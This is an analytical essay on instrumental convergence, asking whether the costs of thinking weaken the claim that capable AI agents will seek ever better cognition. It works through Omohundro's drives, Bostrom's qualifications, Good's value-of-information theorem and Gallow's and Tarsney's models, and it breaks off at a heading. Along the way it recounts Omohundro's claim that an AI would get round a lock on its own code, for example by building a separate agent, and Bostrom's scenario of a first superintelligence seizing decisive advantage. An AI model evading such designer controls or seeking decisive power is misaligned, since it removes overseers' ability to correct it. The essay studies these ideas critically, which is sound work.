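# Does the cost of thinking undermine the claim that capable agents will seek ever better cognition?

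## The argument for cognitive self-improvement and the objection from cost

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with widely different final goals will share certain instrumental goals. An agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some result, such as a person, an animal, a company or a computer program. Its final goal is what it values for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is what it pursues because doing so helps to achieve a final goal. For example, someone who flies to Lisbon for a funeral and someone who flies there to sell carpets have different final goals but share the instrumental goal of getting a plane ticket.

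The thesis has mattered most in the study of artificial intelligence, where it offers a way to predict something about a machine without knowing its final goal. Lists of convergent goals usually include staying in existence, acquiring resources and getting better at thinking. Cognitive self-improvement, meaning any lasting gain in reasoning ability or knowledge that an agent brings about in itself, can seem the safest of these to predict, since it is hard to name a goal that clear thinking doesn't serve. But thinking takes time and energy, the agent has to get information from somewhere, and while it is improving itself it is not pursuing the goal that the improvement was meant to serve.

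### Expected utility

Most of the argument relies on a model of choice from economics. A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for the outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows for certain what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility U of each outcome o by the probability P that action a will produce it, and adds up the products:

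EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

The sum is the action's expected utility. On this model, a rational agent takes the action with the highest sum. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chess program values a win at 1, a draw at 0.5 and a loss at 0. A quiet opening wins 40% of the time and draws another 40%, so its expected utility is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A sharp opening wins 55% of the time and otherwise loses, so its expected utility is 0.55. The program should play the quiet opening, even though it wins less often.

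Better cognition can help such an agent by making its probabilities more accurate or by revealing an action that a worse reasoner would have overlooked. It does not change the agent's utility function U, so in principle an agent can want better cognition whatever U rewards.

### Omohundro's argument from lasting change

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be there unless something explicitly counteracts them. The paper came out in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence in early 2008, and the drive to improve oneself is one of the two with which it opens. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of his ten-minute summary for that conference, gave the reasoning in a very bare form. It goes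 roughly like this:

1. An intelligent system takes the actions that are most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Some of the actions open to it change its own software or hardware.
3. A change of this kind affects everything that the system does afterwards.
4. If the change makes its algorithms more efficient, or lets it learn faster, then the system does better at its goal for the whole of its future.
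5. So the system has a strong reason to look for such changes and to make them.

None of the steps depends on what the goal is, so a system that aims to win chess games and one that aims to prove theorems can both follow them and converge on the same conclusion.

The argument depends mostly on how long the improvement lasts. A better search algorithm helps in every later game, whereas a good move helps in only one, and in Omohundro's words the system will have "better performance forever". How much an agent gains from this depends on its horizon, the length of future over which outcomes count toward its goal, so a program with one game left to play gains little.

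Permanence also makes self-modification risky, because a botched change that subtly altered the system's goals would set all its later behaviour against its current ones. Omohundro concluded that systems will deliberate carefully before they modify themselves and will first seek a detailed model of how they work. That requires still more cognition, a sizeable cost that the agent has to meet before it gets any benefit.

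He did not think that designers could easily block the drive, because an intelligent system would treat a lock on its own code as one more problem to solve, for example by building a separate agent to do the improved computation on its behalf. He drew a parallel with people, who at the time supported a self-improvement industry that he put at $8 billion. This is weak evidence, and *AI prediction case study 5* argues that if the humans who want to improve themselves count in favour of the thesis, the ones who don't should count against it. The Puritan John Cotton thought that learning and wit made a person fitter to act for Satan, and many people trade some of their mental ability for other pleasures or give up demanding careers. So the thesis needs an extra assumption, either that superintelligent machines will differ in motivation from a good part of the human race, or that ordinary people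 would acquire the drives if they were made superintelligent. A defender can reply that humans have many final goals, ease and piety among them, and that an agent with a single goal would have fewer reasons not to improve itself. That reply seems fair, but it doesn't help with the cases in which people decline to study simply because it would take too long.

### Where Omohundro puts the cost

Omohundro mentions cost in only one clause of the talk. He cited the expected utility theorem from economics, according to which other agents can exploit anyone who does not behave as an expected-utility maximiser. His example is someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis, and so drives in circles, burning fuel without ending up anywhere better by their own preferences. He argued that a self-improving system will look for all such vulnerabilities in itself, including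 those that nobody is exploiting yet, and have an incentive to remove them "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The argument depends on that condition, but he did not say how often it will hold.

Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, was more explicit. He wrote that efficiency improvements have only the one-time cost of discovering and implementing them, while their benefits last for the system's lifetime, and that improvements are worth more the sooner they are made. This adds costs to the 2008 argument, in a comparison designed to favor improvement.

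Comparing a one-time use of resources with a recurring benefit is probably right for a faster algorithm, since the improved system also uses less computation each time it runs. The comparison fits other cognitive gains less well. A larger memory needs power for as long as the agent keeps it, and a more thorough planning method may take longer on every decision. In those cases the extra use of resources recurs along with the benefit, and a long future multiplies both.

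The 2013 text also includes Omohundro's resource balance principle, which limits how much thinking an agent should do, although he did not present it as a limit. A rational system divides its resources among its parts so that a little more for any one of them would add the same amount of expected utility. If one part would add more than the others, the system should shift resources to it. He applied the principle to computation, memory and even work on mathematical theorems. It follows that a chess robot should use computing time to improve its search only until the next hour would be more useful for playing.

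In slides for an earlier talk, Omohundro (2011) wrote down the formula for a fully rational agent and noted that the computation takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where S is the number of possible sensations, A the number of possible actions and N the number of moments at which the agent acts. To use invented numbers, an agent with two sensations, two actions and 50 moments would need about 6 × 10^31 steps. Real systems therefore have to fall short of full rationality, and it makes sense to ask which design performs best with the computing power available. In some environments, a very simple design is best. Omohundro's example is a corridor with food at the left end and an electric shock at the right, where no amount of further thought could improve on always moving left.

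In the same slides, Omohundro makes his most general statement about self-improvement, that every limited AI will want it and fully rational systems "have no need". He conjectured that self-improving minds converge on a good approximation to the best mind for their computational resources. His account therefore implies that, at any given level of resources, there is a point at which improvement is finished. That point moves, because he also expected systems to seek more resources and to become more rational as they got them.

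### Bostrom's qualifications

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) gave instrumental convergence its name. He avoided the word "drive" because it suggested a psychological urge to him. He pointed out that nobody has a drive to fill out a tax return, although people with all sorts of aims have reason to file one. His formal thesis says that certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that this implies many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The objection from cost applies to the inference from the first claim to the second.

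In his section on cognitive enhancement, he first argues that better rationality and intelligence tend to improve an agent's decisions and so make it more likely to achieve its goals. He would expect many types of agent to want them, along with many kinds of information. He then spends more space on the exceptions than on this general claim.

One exception concerns incoherent beliefs. Suppose an agent assigns a probability of 60% to rain tomorrow and also 60% to no rain. It will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains and another 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it stays dry. It has then spent $1.20 to receive exactly $1 whatever the weather. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book, and they often use it to show that a rational agent's beliefs must obey the laws of probability. Bostrom replied that an agent which doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker, or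 which simply refuses to bet, loses little by being incoherent and saves the effort of correcting its beliefs. Omohundro, by contrast, expected a system to seek out every possible vulnerability. Bostrom's view seems more plausible, because the Dutch book theorem shows that an incoherent agent could lose money but not whether the likely loss outweighs the effort of correcting its beliefs.

Another exception is an agent with access to reliable expert advice, because it may need little intelligence or knowledge of its own. Other exceptions are agents whose final goals include not knowing certain things, and agents that do better in dealings with others if they are, or appear to be, less well informed.

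The plainest exception arises when knowledge and intelligence take time and effort to acquire, or need extra storage and processing. An agent "might prefer less knowledge and less intelligence" in that case. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain, the cerebral ganglion. This behavior evolved and the larva doesn't deliberate about it, but it still illustrates the tradeoff. A brain is worth the resources it uses while there are decisions left for it to improve, and a creature that will never again choose where to live has very few. The sea squirt also goes further than declining to get smarter, since it gives up capacity it already has.

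Both authors allow the same kind of saving even in an agent's utility function, the part they otherwise expect it to protect most closely. If storing some of that function takes a lot of resources and that portion will almost never matter, the agent has reason to delete it.

Bostrom did describe one special case in which a rational agent would place "a very high instrumental value on cognitive enhancement". The agent's final goal must be fairly unbounded, meaning that more resources always serve it better, as with making as many paperclips as possible. The agent must also be in a position to become the first superintelligence, and so perhaps to gain a decisive advantage over everyone else and shape the future as it likes. The reasoning is sound if one grants these conditions, because being first would secure nearly everything the agent could ever want. But it does not apply to an agent with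 a modest goal that it can fully achieve, or to one that reaches superintelligence second.

Bostrom used the word "unlimited" for acquiring resources, not for improving cognition, though readers of the convergence literature sometimes come away with the stronger idea that an intelligent agent will go on improving its mind without end. He argued that a superintelligence with no serious rivals would, for an extremely wide range of final goals, want to acquire resources without limit, because a single self-reproducing space probe could start a process of expansion whose cost keeps falling. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use the surplus to build computers and calculate better ways of running that region, and he thought this optimising might continue indefinitely despite steeply declining returns. (A footnote extends the point to an agent that wants just 32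 paperclips and keeps rechecking its count.) All of this depends on the cost being negligible or shrinking. Bostrom expected that further acquisition would often not be worth it for an agent that lacked the technology for low-cost expansion, or whose equally powerful competitors had already taken the available resources.

### The objection from cost

Bostrom's exceptions are compatible with a general rule that capable agents will seek better cognition. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk*, a post that was circulating on the forum LessWrong by November 2011, challenges the rule itself. It criticizes the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which an AI improves itself, uses the gain to improve itself further, and so quickly surpasses human ability. The post suggests that each increase in intelligence makes the next one take more computation and a longer search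 for the discovery it depends on. If the computation and time required vastly outweigh the gain, becoming more intelligent may not be in the interest of even a perfectly rational agent. The agent could do better by using the intelligence it already has to pursue its final goals directly, or by investing in something else, such as more efficient sensors.

What the objection adds to Bostrom's list is the idea of opportunity cost: what the resources spent on thinking would have achieved in their best other use, measured by the agent's own goal. An improvement can be real, permanent and useful and still be a poor purchase, because something else was a better one. Omohundro's five steps don't rule this out. They establish that a lasting improvement has lasting benefits, and they leave open whether it beats the alternatives. (The example of sensors is slightly awkward for the objection, since better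 sensors bring knowledge, and a lasting gain in knowledge is itself a cognitive improvement. The choice there is between two ways of getting smarter.)

The post gives little reason to think that agents will in fact stop seeking better cognition. Its argument depends on how fast costs rise, which the author doesn't measure, conceding that "We simply don't know if intelligence is instrumental or quickly hits diminishing returns." One reader tried to strengthen the case by pointing out that designing circuits and managing memory involve problems with no known efficient general solution, so improving hardware and software might soon require a great deal of computation. The same commenter then gave reasons to doubt this, chiefly that the cases that come up in practice may be much easier than the worst ones. Another replied that a system could still improve itself by getting better at a vast number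 of easier problems.

A different reply focused on the benefits of thinking. Suppose an algorithm needs a one-kilowatt computer cluster to run and makes whatever it controls 5% more efficient. It would use far more power than it saved in a robot vacuum cleaner that draws a few watts, but it would be well worth running in a power station. On those figures, it would break even on a machine that uses 20 kilowatts, since 5% of that is the one kilowatt the cluster consumes. The algorithm is equally clever in both places, so there may be no general answer to whether a given piece of intelligence is worth the resources it uses.

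In an exchange under the post, one commenter argued that general intelligence is instrumental by definition, because it is the ability to acquire and apply information. Another replied that intelligence is useful but has a cost, that only a few tens of species have developed it, and that even if more of it would help an AI achieve its goals, acquiring more need not be worth the effort. The biological argument is loose, since evolution may have failed to produce intelligence for reasons other than its cost. Still, both commenters can be right, because intelligence can be useful even when acquiring more of it isn't worth the effort.

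### Three claims

"Agents will want to think better" can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

- The value claim: better cognition would help most agents if they had it.
- The pursuit claim: most capable agents will find better cognition worth its price and seek it.
- The no-limit claim: most capable agents will never reach a point where further improvement stops being worth its price.

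If every available improvement costs an agent more than it returns, that agent is a counterexample to the pursuit claim but not to the value claim. An agent that improves itself ten times and then stops for good is consistent with the pursuit claim but contradicts the no-limit claim.

Omohundro asserted both the value claim and the pursuit claim, and he applied the pursuit claim to virtually every sufficiently powerful system. He qualified it with provisos about expense but did not say how much they limit it. He did not assert the no-limit claim. He came closest when he said he expected systems to keep improving as their resources grow, but his conjecture that they converge on the best mind for given resources counts against that claim.

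Bostrom claimed, with exceptions, that better cognition is valuable to agents. He was more careful than his reputation suggests about whether agents will pursue it. He introduced convergent goals in general as ones that "almost any" intelligent agent is likely to pursue, but he used "many" in both his formal thesis and his sentence about cognitive enhancement, and "many" could be true even if most agents declined. He committed himself to a very high value on enhancement only for an agent that has a fairly unbounded goal and could become the first superintelligence, and even a very high value is finite. He did not claim that agents will seek better cognition without limit.

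*Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* mostly attacks the pursuit claim, although its remark about not knowing whether intelligence is instrumental blurs that claim with the value claim. Its suggestion that each step may take more resources than the one before bears more directly on the no-limit claim. Rising resource demands could eventually end the process but still leave the early steps worth taking. Omohundro would then be right about what a capable agent does first.

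## Why free information is worth having

The value claim is the easiest of the three to defend, and the statistician I. J. Good proved something close to it for one kind of cognitive gain, learning new information. "On the Principle of Total Evidence" (1967) shows that if an agent maximises expected utility, learning free information before it decides never lowers the expected value of its decision.

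*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) retells the puzzle from the philosopher A. J. Ayer that Good was answering. Ayer imagined betting on a horse called Eclipse. We can work out the probability that Eclipse wins given only that the champion jockey is riding, or given that and many other facts about the race. Some philosophers held that both probabilities are correct as a matter of logic, each relative to its own evidence. Anyone would rather bet using the probability based on more evidence, but if both are correct, it is hard to say why. Good answered that acting on more evidence always has at least as high an expected utility, and sometimes a higher one.

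### Good's theorem

Suppose an agent must choose among several actions without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. Write u(a, H) for the utility of action a if hypothesis H is true. An agent that decides straight away takes the action with the highest expected utility, so it can expect

V(now) = max over a of Σ P(H) × u(a, H)

Now suppose that it can first run a free experiment. After each possible result E it revises its probabilities, and then it takes whichever action is best on the revised figures. Weighting each result by its probability gives

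V(after) = Σ over E of P(E) × [max over a of Σ P(H | E) × u(a, H)]

V(now) and V(after) differ in when the agent chooses a. An agent that decides now must commit to one action without seeing the experiment's result, while an agent that waits can choose its action based on the result. The proof depends entirely on the waiting agent being able to ignore the result and take the action it would have chosen now, which would give it exactly V(now). It switches to another action only when that one looks better, so V(after) can't be lower than V(now).

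The value of information is V(after) − V(now), the expected gain from deciding after learning something rather than before, ignoring the information's price. Suppose a prize is in one of two boxes, each equally likely, and the agent receives 100 units for guessing correctly. Without help, it can expect 50. A signal that is right 80% of the time would raise that to 80, so the signal is worth 30. If the signal's price is 40, the agent should turn it down, because buying it would leave an expected 80 − 40 = 40, less than the 50 from guessing.

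The signal sometimes makes the agent worse off. Suppose the agent would have guessed the left-hand box without it. There is a 10% chance that the prize is on the left but the signal points right, in which case the agent loses 100 units it would have won. There is also a 40% chance that the prize is on the right and the signal points there, in which case the agent wins 100 units it would have missed. The average gain is 0.4 × 100 − 0.1 × 100, which is again 30. Good's theorem is about this average, so an unlucky agent can still do worse with the signal than without it.

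Free information can also be worth nothing. If the agent starts out 90% sure that the prize is on the left, a signal pointing right lowers its confidence to about 69%, but left is still the better guess. The agent will guess left whatever the signal shows, so it expects 90 units with or without the signal. In general, V(after) equals V(now) whenever the same action is best, or tied for best, after every possible result, however much the agent's beliefs change.

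Several people found versions of the result before Good. The statistician L. J. Savage proved it in 1954, and the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote a two-page proof that stayed unpublished in Cambridge until Brian Skyrms came across it in 1986. Torsell adds the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, who in 1931 gave two related arguments about a series of bets. In one, she assumed that the bettor's probabilities match how often things happen, and concluded that a better-informed bettor will in fact win at least as much as a less-informed one. In the other, she dropped that assumption and could conclude only that the better-informed bettor's expected winnings, by the bettor's own probabilities, are at least as high.

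Good's theorem gives only the weaker assurance, that an agent expects by its own beliefs to do no worse with free information. Suppose the signal in the example is right 20% of the time but the agent believes it is right 80% of the time. The agent then expects to gain 30 units by following it, but on average loses 30. So an agent that misjudges its sources may be worse off for having free information, but it will still want the information, which is all that a prediction of its behaviour requires.

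### From one agent to most agents

Good's proof works for any utility function, which makes it a natural starting point for an argument about convergence. Tarsney (2025) makes such an argument in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He represents an agent's future as a tree that branches at each of the agent's choices and each chance event. Each plan for moving through the tree gives a lottery, meaning a set of final outcomes with a probability for each. On his simplest definition, one position gives an agent more power than another if it offers every lottery the other does and at least one more.

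Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's final goals by drawing its utility function at random. The draw must favour no outcome in advance, allow every pattern of utilities, and have zero probability of producing an agent that is indifferent to everything. The agent then chooses between two positions, one of which ranks higher by some goal. That goal is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to take the higher-ranked position as the other, strictly convergent if it is more likely to do so, and absolutely convergent if it does so with probability 1. Power in the simple sense is strictly convergent. It becomes absolutely convergent if the more powerful position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, because an agent with any preferences at all can then find something better there.

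The step from power to information is the same as the one in Good's proof. An agent that has learned something for free can still take the action it would have taken otherwise, so every lottery it had before is still available. In the example of the boxes, an agent without the signal has only a 50% chance of guessing correctly. An agent with the signal can get 80% by following it, 50% by ignoring it and 20% by always choosing the other box. The signal is therefore exactly as useful to someone who wants to guess wrong as to someone who wants to guess right. This is a small case of instrumental convergence, since agents with opposite final goals have the same reason to look at the signal.

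Tarsney counts cognitive self-improvement as a way of acquiring information, because a better mind can extract more from the evidence it already has, and he concludes that his results apply to it too. For free information in general, he derives only that it never shrinks the set of lotteries, and this guarantees just weak convergence. An agent that tossed a coin to decide whether to look would satisfy weak convergence. The stronger conclusion, that a random agent is more likely than not to look, requires the information to make some new lottery available. Even then, some agents will gain nothing from it, such as one that likes pointing at left-hand boxes and doesn't care much about the prize.

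### What a price does to the argument

If the signal costs something, the agent can't return to its original position by ignoring it. Suppose it pays 40 units for the signal and then ignores it. It now has an even chance of gaining 60 units or losing 40, and can no longer get the even chance of 100 or nothing that it had before. Each position offers lotteries that the other doesn't, so the theorem about power no longer applies.

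Tarsney acknowledges that most if not all choices involve tradeoffs of this kind, so his simple definition will rarely if ever rank real options. He compares his results to Good's theorem, which he thinks is still informative "even though information is never or almost never literally free". He also shows that his results have some bearing on costly choices. Any agent that isn't wholly indifferent will accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to reach a position that extends its lotteries in every direction, but it may or may not accept a risk to reach one that merely adds some lotteries. How small the risk must be depends on the agent's utility function, which the argument was supposed to do without.

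Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions if it also has to predict what agents with unknown goals will do, so we can't rely on a better measure to settle the cases that involve a trade-off. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving a one-third chance of each of the others. In the other, it can raise the chance of one outcome of its choice to one half, leaving a one-sixth chance of each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with three outcomes worth 1 and one worth 0, expects 1 from the first position and 5/6 from the second. An agent that is hard to please, with one outcome worth 1 and three worth 0, expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which position a random agent is likely to prefer therefore depends on how common each sort of agent is, and we can't infer that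 from our ignorance of agents' final goals.

Because pursuing power can be costly, Tarsney concludes that the claim that power is a convergent goal has some truth but may have limited use for prediction. He makes an exception, much like Bostrom's for a would-be first superintelligence, for agents with a good shot at near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome almost for certain. Most agents would accept large costs for such power, unless they already had very good prospects without it or the costs were very high. He thinks it would be most interesting to calculate how often an agent would seek power when success is unlikely and failure costly, but he leaves that to future research. Similarly, Good's theorem shows only that the value of information is zero or more, so it can't rule out that a given piece is worth less than even a tiny cost.

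### Other conditions on the theorem

The absence of a price is one of at least four conditions that the argument needs:

- The information has no price.
- The agent does not value ignorance for its own sake.
- Looking makes no difference to the facts that the agent is betting on. In particular, no other agent reads its mind and responds to what it knows.
- The agent already knows all the logical consequences of what it believes.

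Good also assumed that the agent becomes certain of whatever it learns, but the theorem does not require this. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the same result for an agent whose evidence leaves it uncertain, such as a driver who glimpses a road sign through fog and becomes a little more confident that the turning is to the left.

In his blog post *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls the theorem's conclusion "clearly false" and examines what the proof presupposes. The algebra is sound, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the proof's assumptions.

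Some agents on Bostrom's list of exceptions would rather not know certain things, so they don't meet the condition about valuing ignorance. They are only a minor problem for a defender of convergence, because an agent with unknown goals could just as well value knowledge for its own sake.

Agents that respond to what one knows cause more trouble. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, describes a case he calls Pay for Ignorance. An agent named Sia wants only paperclips and values each one equally. She first chooses whether to pay 90 paperclips, and then whether to pay 1. The day before, a predictor analysed her program and predicted whether she would pay the 1. If the predictor expected her to pay it, 100 extra paperclips are already waiting for her. After her first choice, the predictor tells her the prediction unless she paid the 90. The predictor is never wrong, and Sia knows all of this.

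Gallow supposes that Sia follows evidential decision theory, so she does whatever she would be gladdest to learn she had done. If she reaches the second decision without knowing the prediction, she pays, because her paying would be a sign that the 100 paperclips are there. If she does know the prediction, she doesn't pay, because paying would just lose her one paperclip whether or not the 100 are there. A predictor that is never wrong will have foreseen this and given her nothing.

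At her first decision, she can foresee that she will end up with 0 paperclips if she accepts the free information, and with 100 − 90 − 1 = 9 if she pays 90 to remain ignorant. A Sia who reasons backwards from what she will later do therefore pays the 90. She would pay any price below 99 to avoid hearing the free prediction.

Good's proof fails for her because she can't ignore the prediction. Once she hears it, she will act on it, and the predictor has already taken that into account. Gallow contrasts her with a resolute agent, which chooses the best overall plan at the start and sticks to it. That agent keeps its 90 paperclips, hears the prediction, pays the 1 anyway, and ends up with 99. An agent that can bind itself in advance would do equally well. So the information harms only an agent that can't commit to ignoring it.

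This case is contrived, and it depends on the agent's decision theory as well as the predictor. Gallow says he could make the same points about an agent that follows causal decision theory, which considers only what an action brings about, instead of evidential decision theory. But that agent would never pay the 1 paperclip, whether or not it knew the prediction, so it would gain nothing from ignorance here. Showing that it can gain from ignorance would take a different case. More ordinary situations have the same structure. A negotiator who doesn't know her client's highest offer can't give it away under pressure, and may get a better price as a result. Such cases show that the theorem needs its condition about other agents, but not how often that condition fails.

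The word "free" is also ambiguous. Gallow remarks that "Cost-free abilities are never instrumentally disvaluable" simply because of what "cost-free" means, and that the same is true of cost-free birthday candles. If "free" means that the information has no drawback of any kind, its value is never negative, but this is close to a truism. If it means only that nobody charges for the information, its value can be negative, as it is for Sia. Tarsney answers the complaint about triviality by saying that elementary results can still be informative, since his also show when an agent will accept some cost. That seems right, though his results don't show how much cost the agent will accept.

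### Learning facts and thinking harder

The condition about logical consequences matters most for cognitive self-improvement. Suppose an agent gets 100 units for saying correctly whether 8,051 is a prime number. No experiment would help, because the answer already follows from the rules of arithmetic. An agent that knew all the consequences of its beliefs would see at once that 8,051 = 83 × 97, so it would gain nothing by calculating. A person who can't tell, and who thinks the two answers equally likely, expects 50 units without calculating and 100 after calculating correctly. The calculation is worth 50 units to this person, but Good's theorem doesn't cover the case. The theorem assumes that the agent's probabilities obey the laws of probability, which assign a probability of 1 to any statement that follows from what the agent is certain of.

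In his treatment of self-improvement, Tarsney models new information as a chance event followed by a choice, which he admits involves "a bit of idealization". This model suits a coin toss or a forecast, but it works less well for extracting more from existing evidence, because an ideal reasoner has already extracted everything and nothing is left to chance. One can repair the argument by letting the agent be uncertain about the results of its own calculations and treating each result as evidence. Good's inequality then holds if the agent's uncertainty about mathematics is coherent in the same way as its uncertainty about the weather. It is not obvious that a limited reasoner would meet that standard, since limited reasoners are the ones whose beliefs fail to be coherent.

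Evidence also differs from self-improvement in that it leaves the agent's way of making decisions unchanged. Tarsney assumes that the agent is certain it will keep its utility function and continue to maximise expected utility. An agent that rewrites its own reasoning can't take this for granted, which is why Omohundro expected agents to be so cautious about modifying themselves.

Thinking also almost always takes time and effort, even when the information is free. An agent can be given a report at no charge, but it still has to read the report and work out the implications, which only an ideal reasoner could do instantly. Good touched on this when he extended his theorem to information that an agent already holds. He argued that looking something up in one's own records is a kind of observation, and that the theorem justifies it "provided that the cost is negligible", in words that Torsell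 quotes.

The best-known formal models of convergence mostly leave out this work. Tarsney describes the model of Turner and colleagues (2021) as one in which an agent moves endlessly among a finite set of states and tries to maximise the sum of its rewards, with later rewards counting for less. Results about the best course of action in such a setting can show that it often keeps options open. They don't show that an agent would benefit from getting better at finding the best course, because an agent that already follows it has nothing to improve.

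Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) make the assumption explicit in their model in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*. They divide the universe into regions, and in each region an agent can use up or gain resources. The agent "simply takes the best possible strategy" of all those that its resources allow. They prove that if the agent doesn't care what happens in some region, and can extract resources there that would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, then every best strategy involves extracting them. The theorem assumes that the extraction will replace whatever resources it uses, as a solar panel eventually generates as much energy as went into making it, but doesn't prove that it will.

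In one worked example, the agent wants as many bits as possible set to 1, and it can burn bits for energy to flip others. It burns nearly all the bits in the region it doesn't care about, and never has to spend energy working out which bits to burn.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares recognised the limitation. They wrote that assuming an agent can really maximise expected utility amounts to assuming that it is more or less omniscient. They could represent computing power crudely, by letting the agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires certain resources, but they called such devices ad hoc, and this one lets the agent act more often without improving its choices. They suggested that a model of limited reasoners might reveal convergent goals that theirs could not, such as acquiring computing power, learning logical truths that are hard to compute, and becoming more rational.

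## Useful to have is not the same as worth pursuing

Being a billionaire would help most people do whatever they want to do, but few of them try to become one. Gallow says the wealth would help him pursue his own ends, but he doesn't value it more than the time it would take to get, and he might well fail. He uses this example to challenge the step in Bostrom's thesis from what would help an agent to what the agent is likely to pursue.

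Gallow splits the thesis into two claims, which parallel the value claim and the pursuit claim about cognition. The first is that resources, technology, greater intelligence and so on would probably be useful to Sia, a superintelligent agent with unknown desires. The second is that it would probably be rational for her to pursue them. Gallow finds the claim about usefulness plausible for some items on Bostrom's list, but he denies that the claim about pursuit follows from it. Whether Sia should pursue something also depends on what the attempt would cost and risk, how likely it is to succeed, and what else she could do instead.

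Suppose, with invented numbers, that an upgrade would be worth 100 units to an agent that had it. Trying to get it takes time worth 40 units and succeeds 30% of the time. The agent would be better off with the upgrade, but the attempt has an expected gain of 0.3 × 100 − 40 = −10, so it shouldn't try. If the chance of success were 50%, the expected gain would be 10, so it should try.

People often say that an AI "will be incentivised" to get something, which can mean either that the AI would benefit from having it or that pursuing it would be rational for the AI. This ambiguity makes the gap between the two claims easy to miss. Gallow calls sliding between them a motte-and-bailey, in which someone defends a modest claim when challenged and relies on a bolder one the rest of the time. Some people have told him that a superintelligence would find improvements much less costly than we do. He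 answers that a cost is something the agent doesn't want, so this objection already assumes something about Sia's desires.

He also questions whether power is useful, at least when "power" means having more options. Choosing takes longer when there are more options, and it can be rational to prefer a short list chosen by someone else.

Gallow's other example is a Sia whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. She doesn't need to enhance her own cognition first, and doing so would delay the milk. This is convincing for a long course of self-improvement but less so for a short one, since if ten seconds spent finding out about a closed road would save her five minutes, she should spend them. The example shows that a goal can make improvement irrational in some situations, which is compatible with most goals favouring it in most situations. Gallow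 accepts that single cases don't count against a thesis about what is likely, so he builds a model to estimate the likelihood.

### Random desires

The model starts from a finite list of "worlds", Gallow's term for the ways things could be, as far as Sia knows. Sia's desires serve as her utility function, which assigns each world W a higher number the better it satisfies her. Each world has some probability P_A(W) if she performs act A, and she chooses an act that maximises expected utility.

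We don't know what Sia wants, so Gallow draws her desires at random, on three conditions:

- Equal means: we don't expect any world to satisfy her better than any other. The common expected value is μ.
- Symmetry: her liking for a world is as likely to exceed μ by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Independence: learning how much she likes some worlds tells us nothing about how much she likes the others.

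He then proves (Proposition 3) that Sia is as likely to prefer any act A to any other act B as to prefer B to A. Each possible Sia has a mirror image, who likes each world as far above μ as the original likes it below, and vice versa. The conditions make the two equally likely. Whenever the original prefers A, her mirror image prefers B, so neither preference can be more likely than the other.

Sia has only an even chance of preferring to spend tomorrow on an upgrade rather than on something else. This looks worse for the claim that capable agents will seek ever better cognition than the objection from cost did, because the proof doesn't depend on upgrades having a cost.

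But the proof holds P_A fixed while Sia's desires vary. That suits an act like pressing a button, which does the same thing whoever presses it. It suits an upgrade less well, because what happens afterward depends on what the agent wants. A chess player who becomes smarter will win more games if she wants to win, but will find better ways to lose if she wants to lose. Proposition 3 therefore applies to an upgrade only together with a complete plan for using it, and most agents would reject most such plans. To find out how many agents would choose the upgrade, we have to let each one use it in its own way.

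### Acts that leave less to chance

When Sia has three or more acts to choose from, some may be more likely than others to come out best. Gallow argues in Proposition 4 that she is more likely to choose an act the less it leaves to chance. To prove this, he assumes that how much she likes each world follows a bell curve, with the same centre and width for every world. He also assumes what he calls a grand-world decision, in which each world is described in enough detail that no world could result from two different acts.

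He measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding up the squares and taking the square root:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

An act whose outcome is certain scores 1. An act with two equally likely outcomes scores √(0.25 + 0.25), or about 0.71, and one with four scores 0.5.

The result arises because Sia's expected utility for an uncertain act averages how much she likes several possible worlds, and such averages tend to stay near the middle. An act with a certain outcome leads to a single world, which she may love or hate. An act usually has to be far above the middle to beat several rivals, so the certain act is more likely to be her favourite. It is also more likely to be her least favourite, because its utility is more likely to be far below the middle too.

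The effect can be small. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and a third is a coin toss between two other outcomes. On Gallow's assumptions, the toss is the best act for about 30% of random agents, and each of the other two is best for about 35%. He also proves that in a grand-world decision among n acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given one. With three acts, that minimum is 25%, however unpredictable an act's outcome is.

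Gallow tentatively thinks that enhancing Sia's cognition probably leaves more to chance, because she can't know what she will choose once she is smarter. If so, she is slightly less likely to pursue it than some more predictable act. But it isn't clear that enhancement does leave more to chance. In the earlier example, an agent has to guess which of two boxes contains a prize. Without help it has an even chance, which scores 0.71. With a signal that is right 80% of the time, it scores √(0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.82. So if we count only whether it gets the prize, the information leaves less to chance.

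Similarly, a weak chess player who hands the game to a strong program can predict who will win but not which moves the program will make. Whether better cognition makes the future more or less predictable therefore depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Gallow describes worlds very finely, which favours his conclusion, but an agent that only wanted to win would have no reason to care about the extra detail.

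### What independence leaves out

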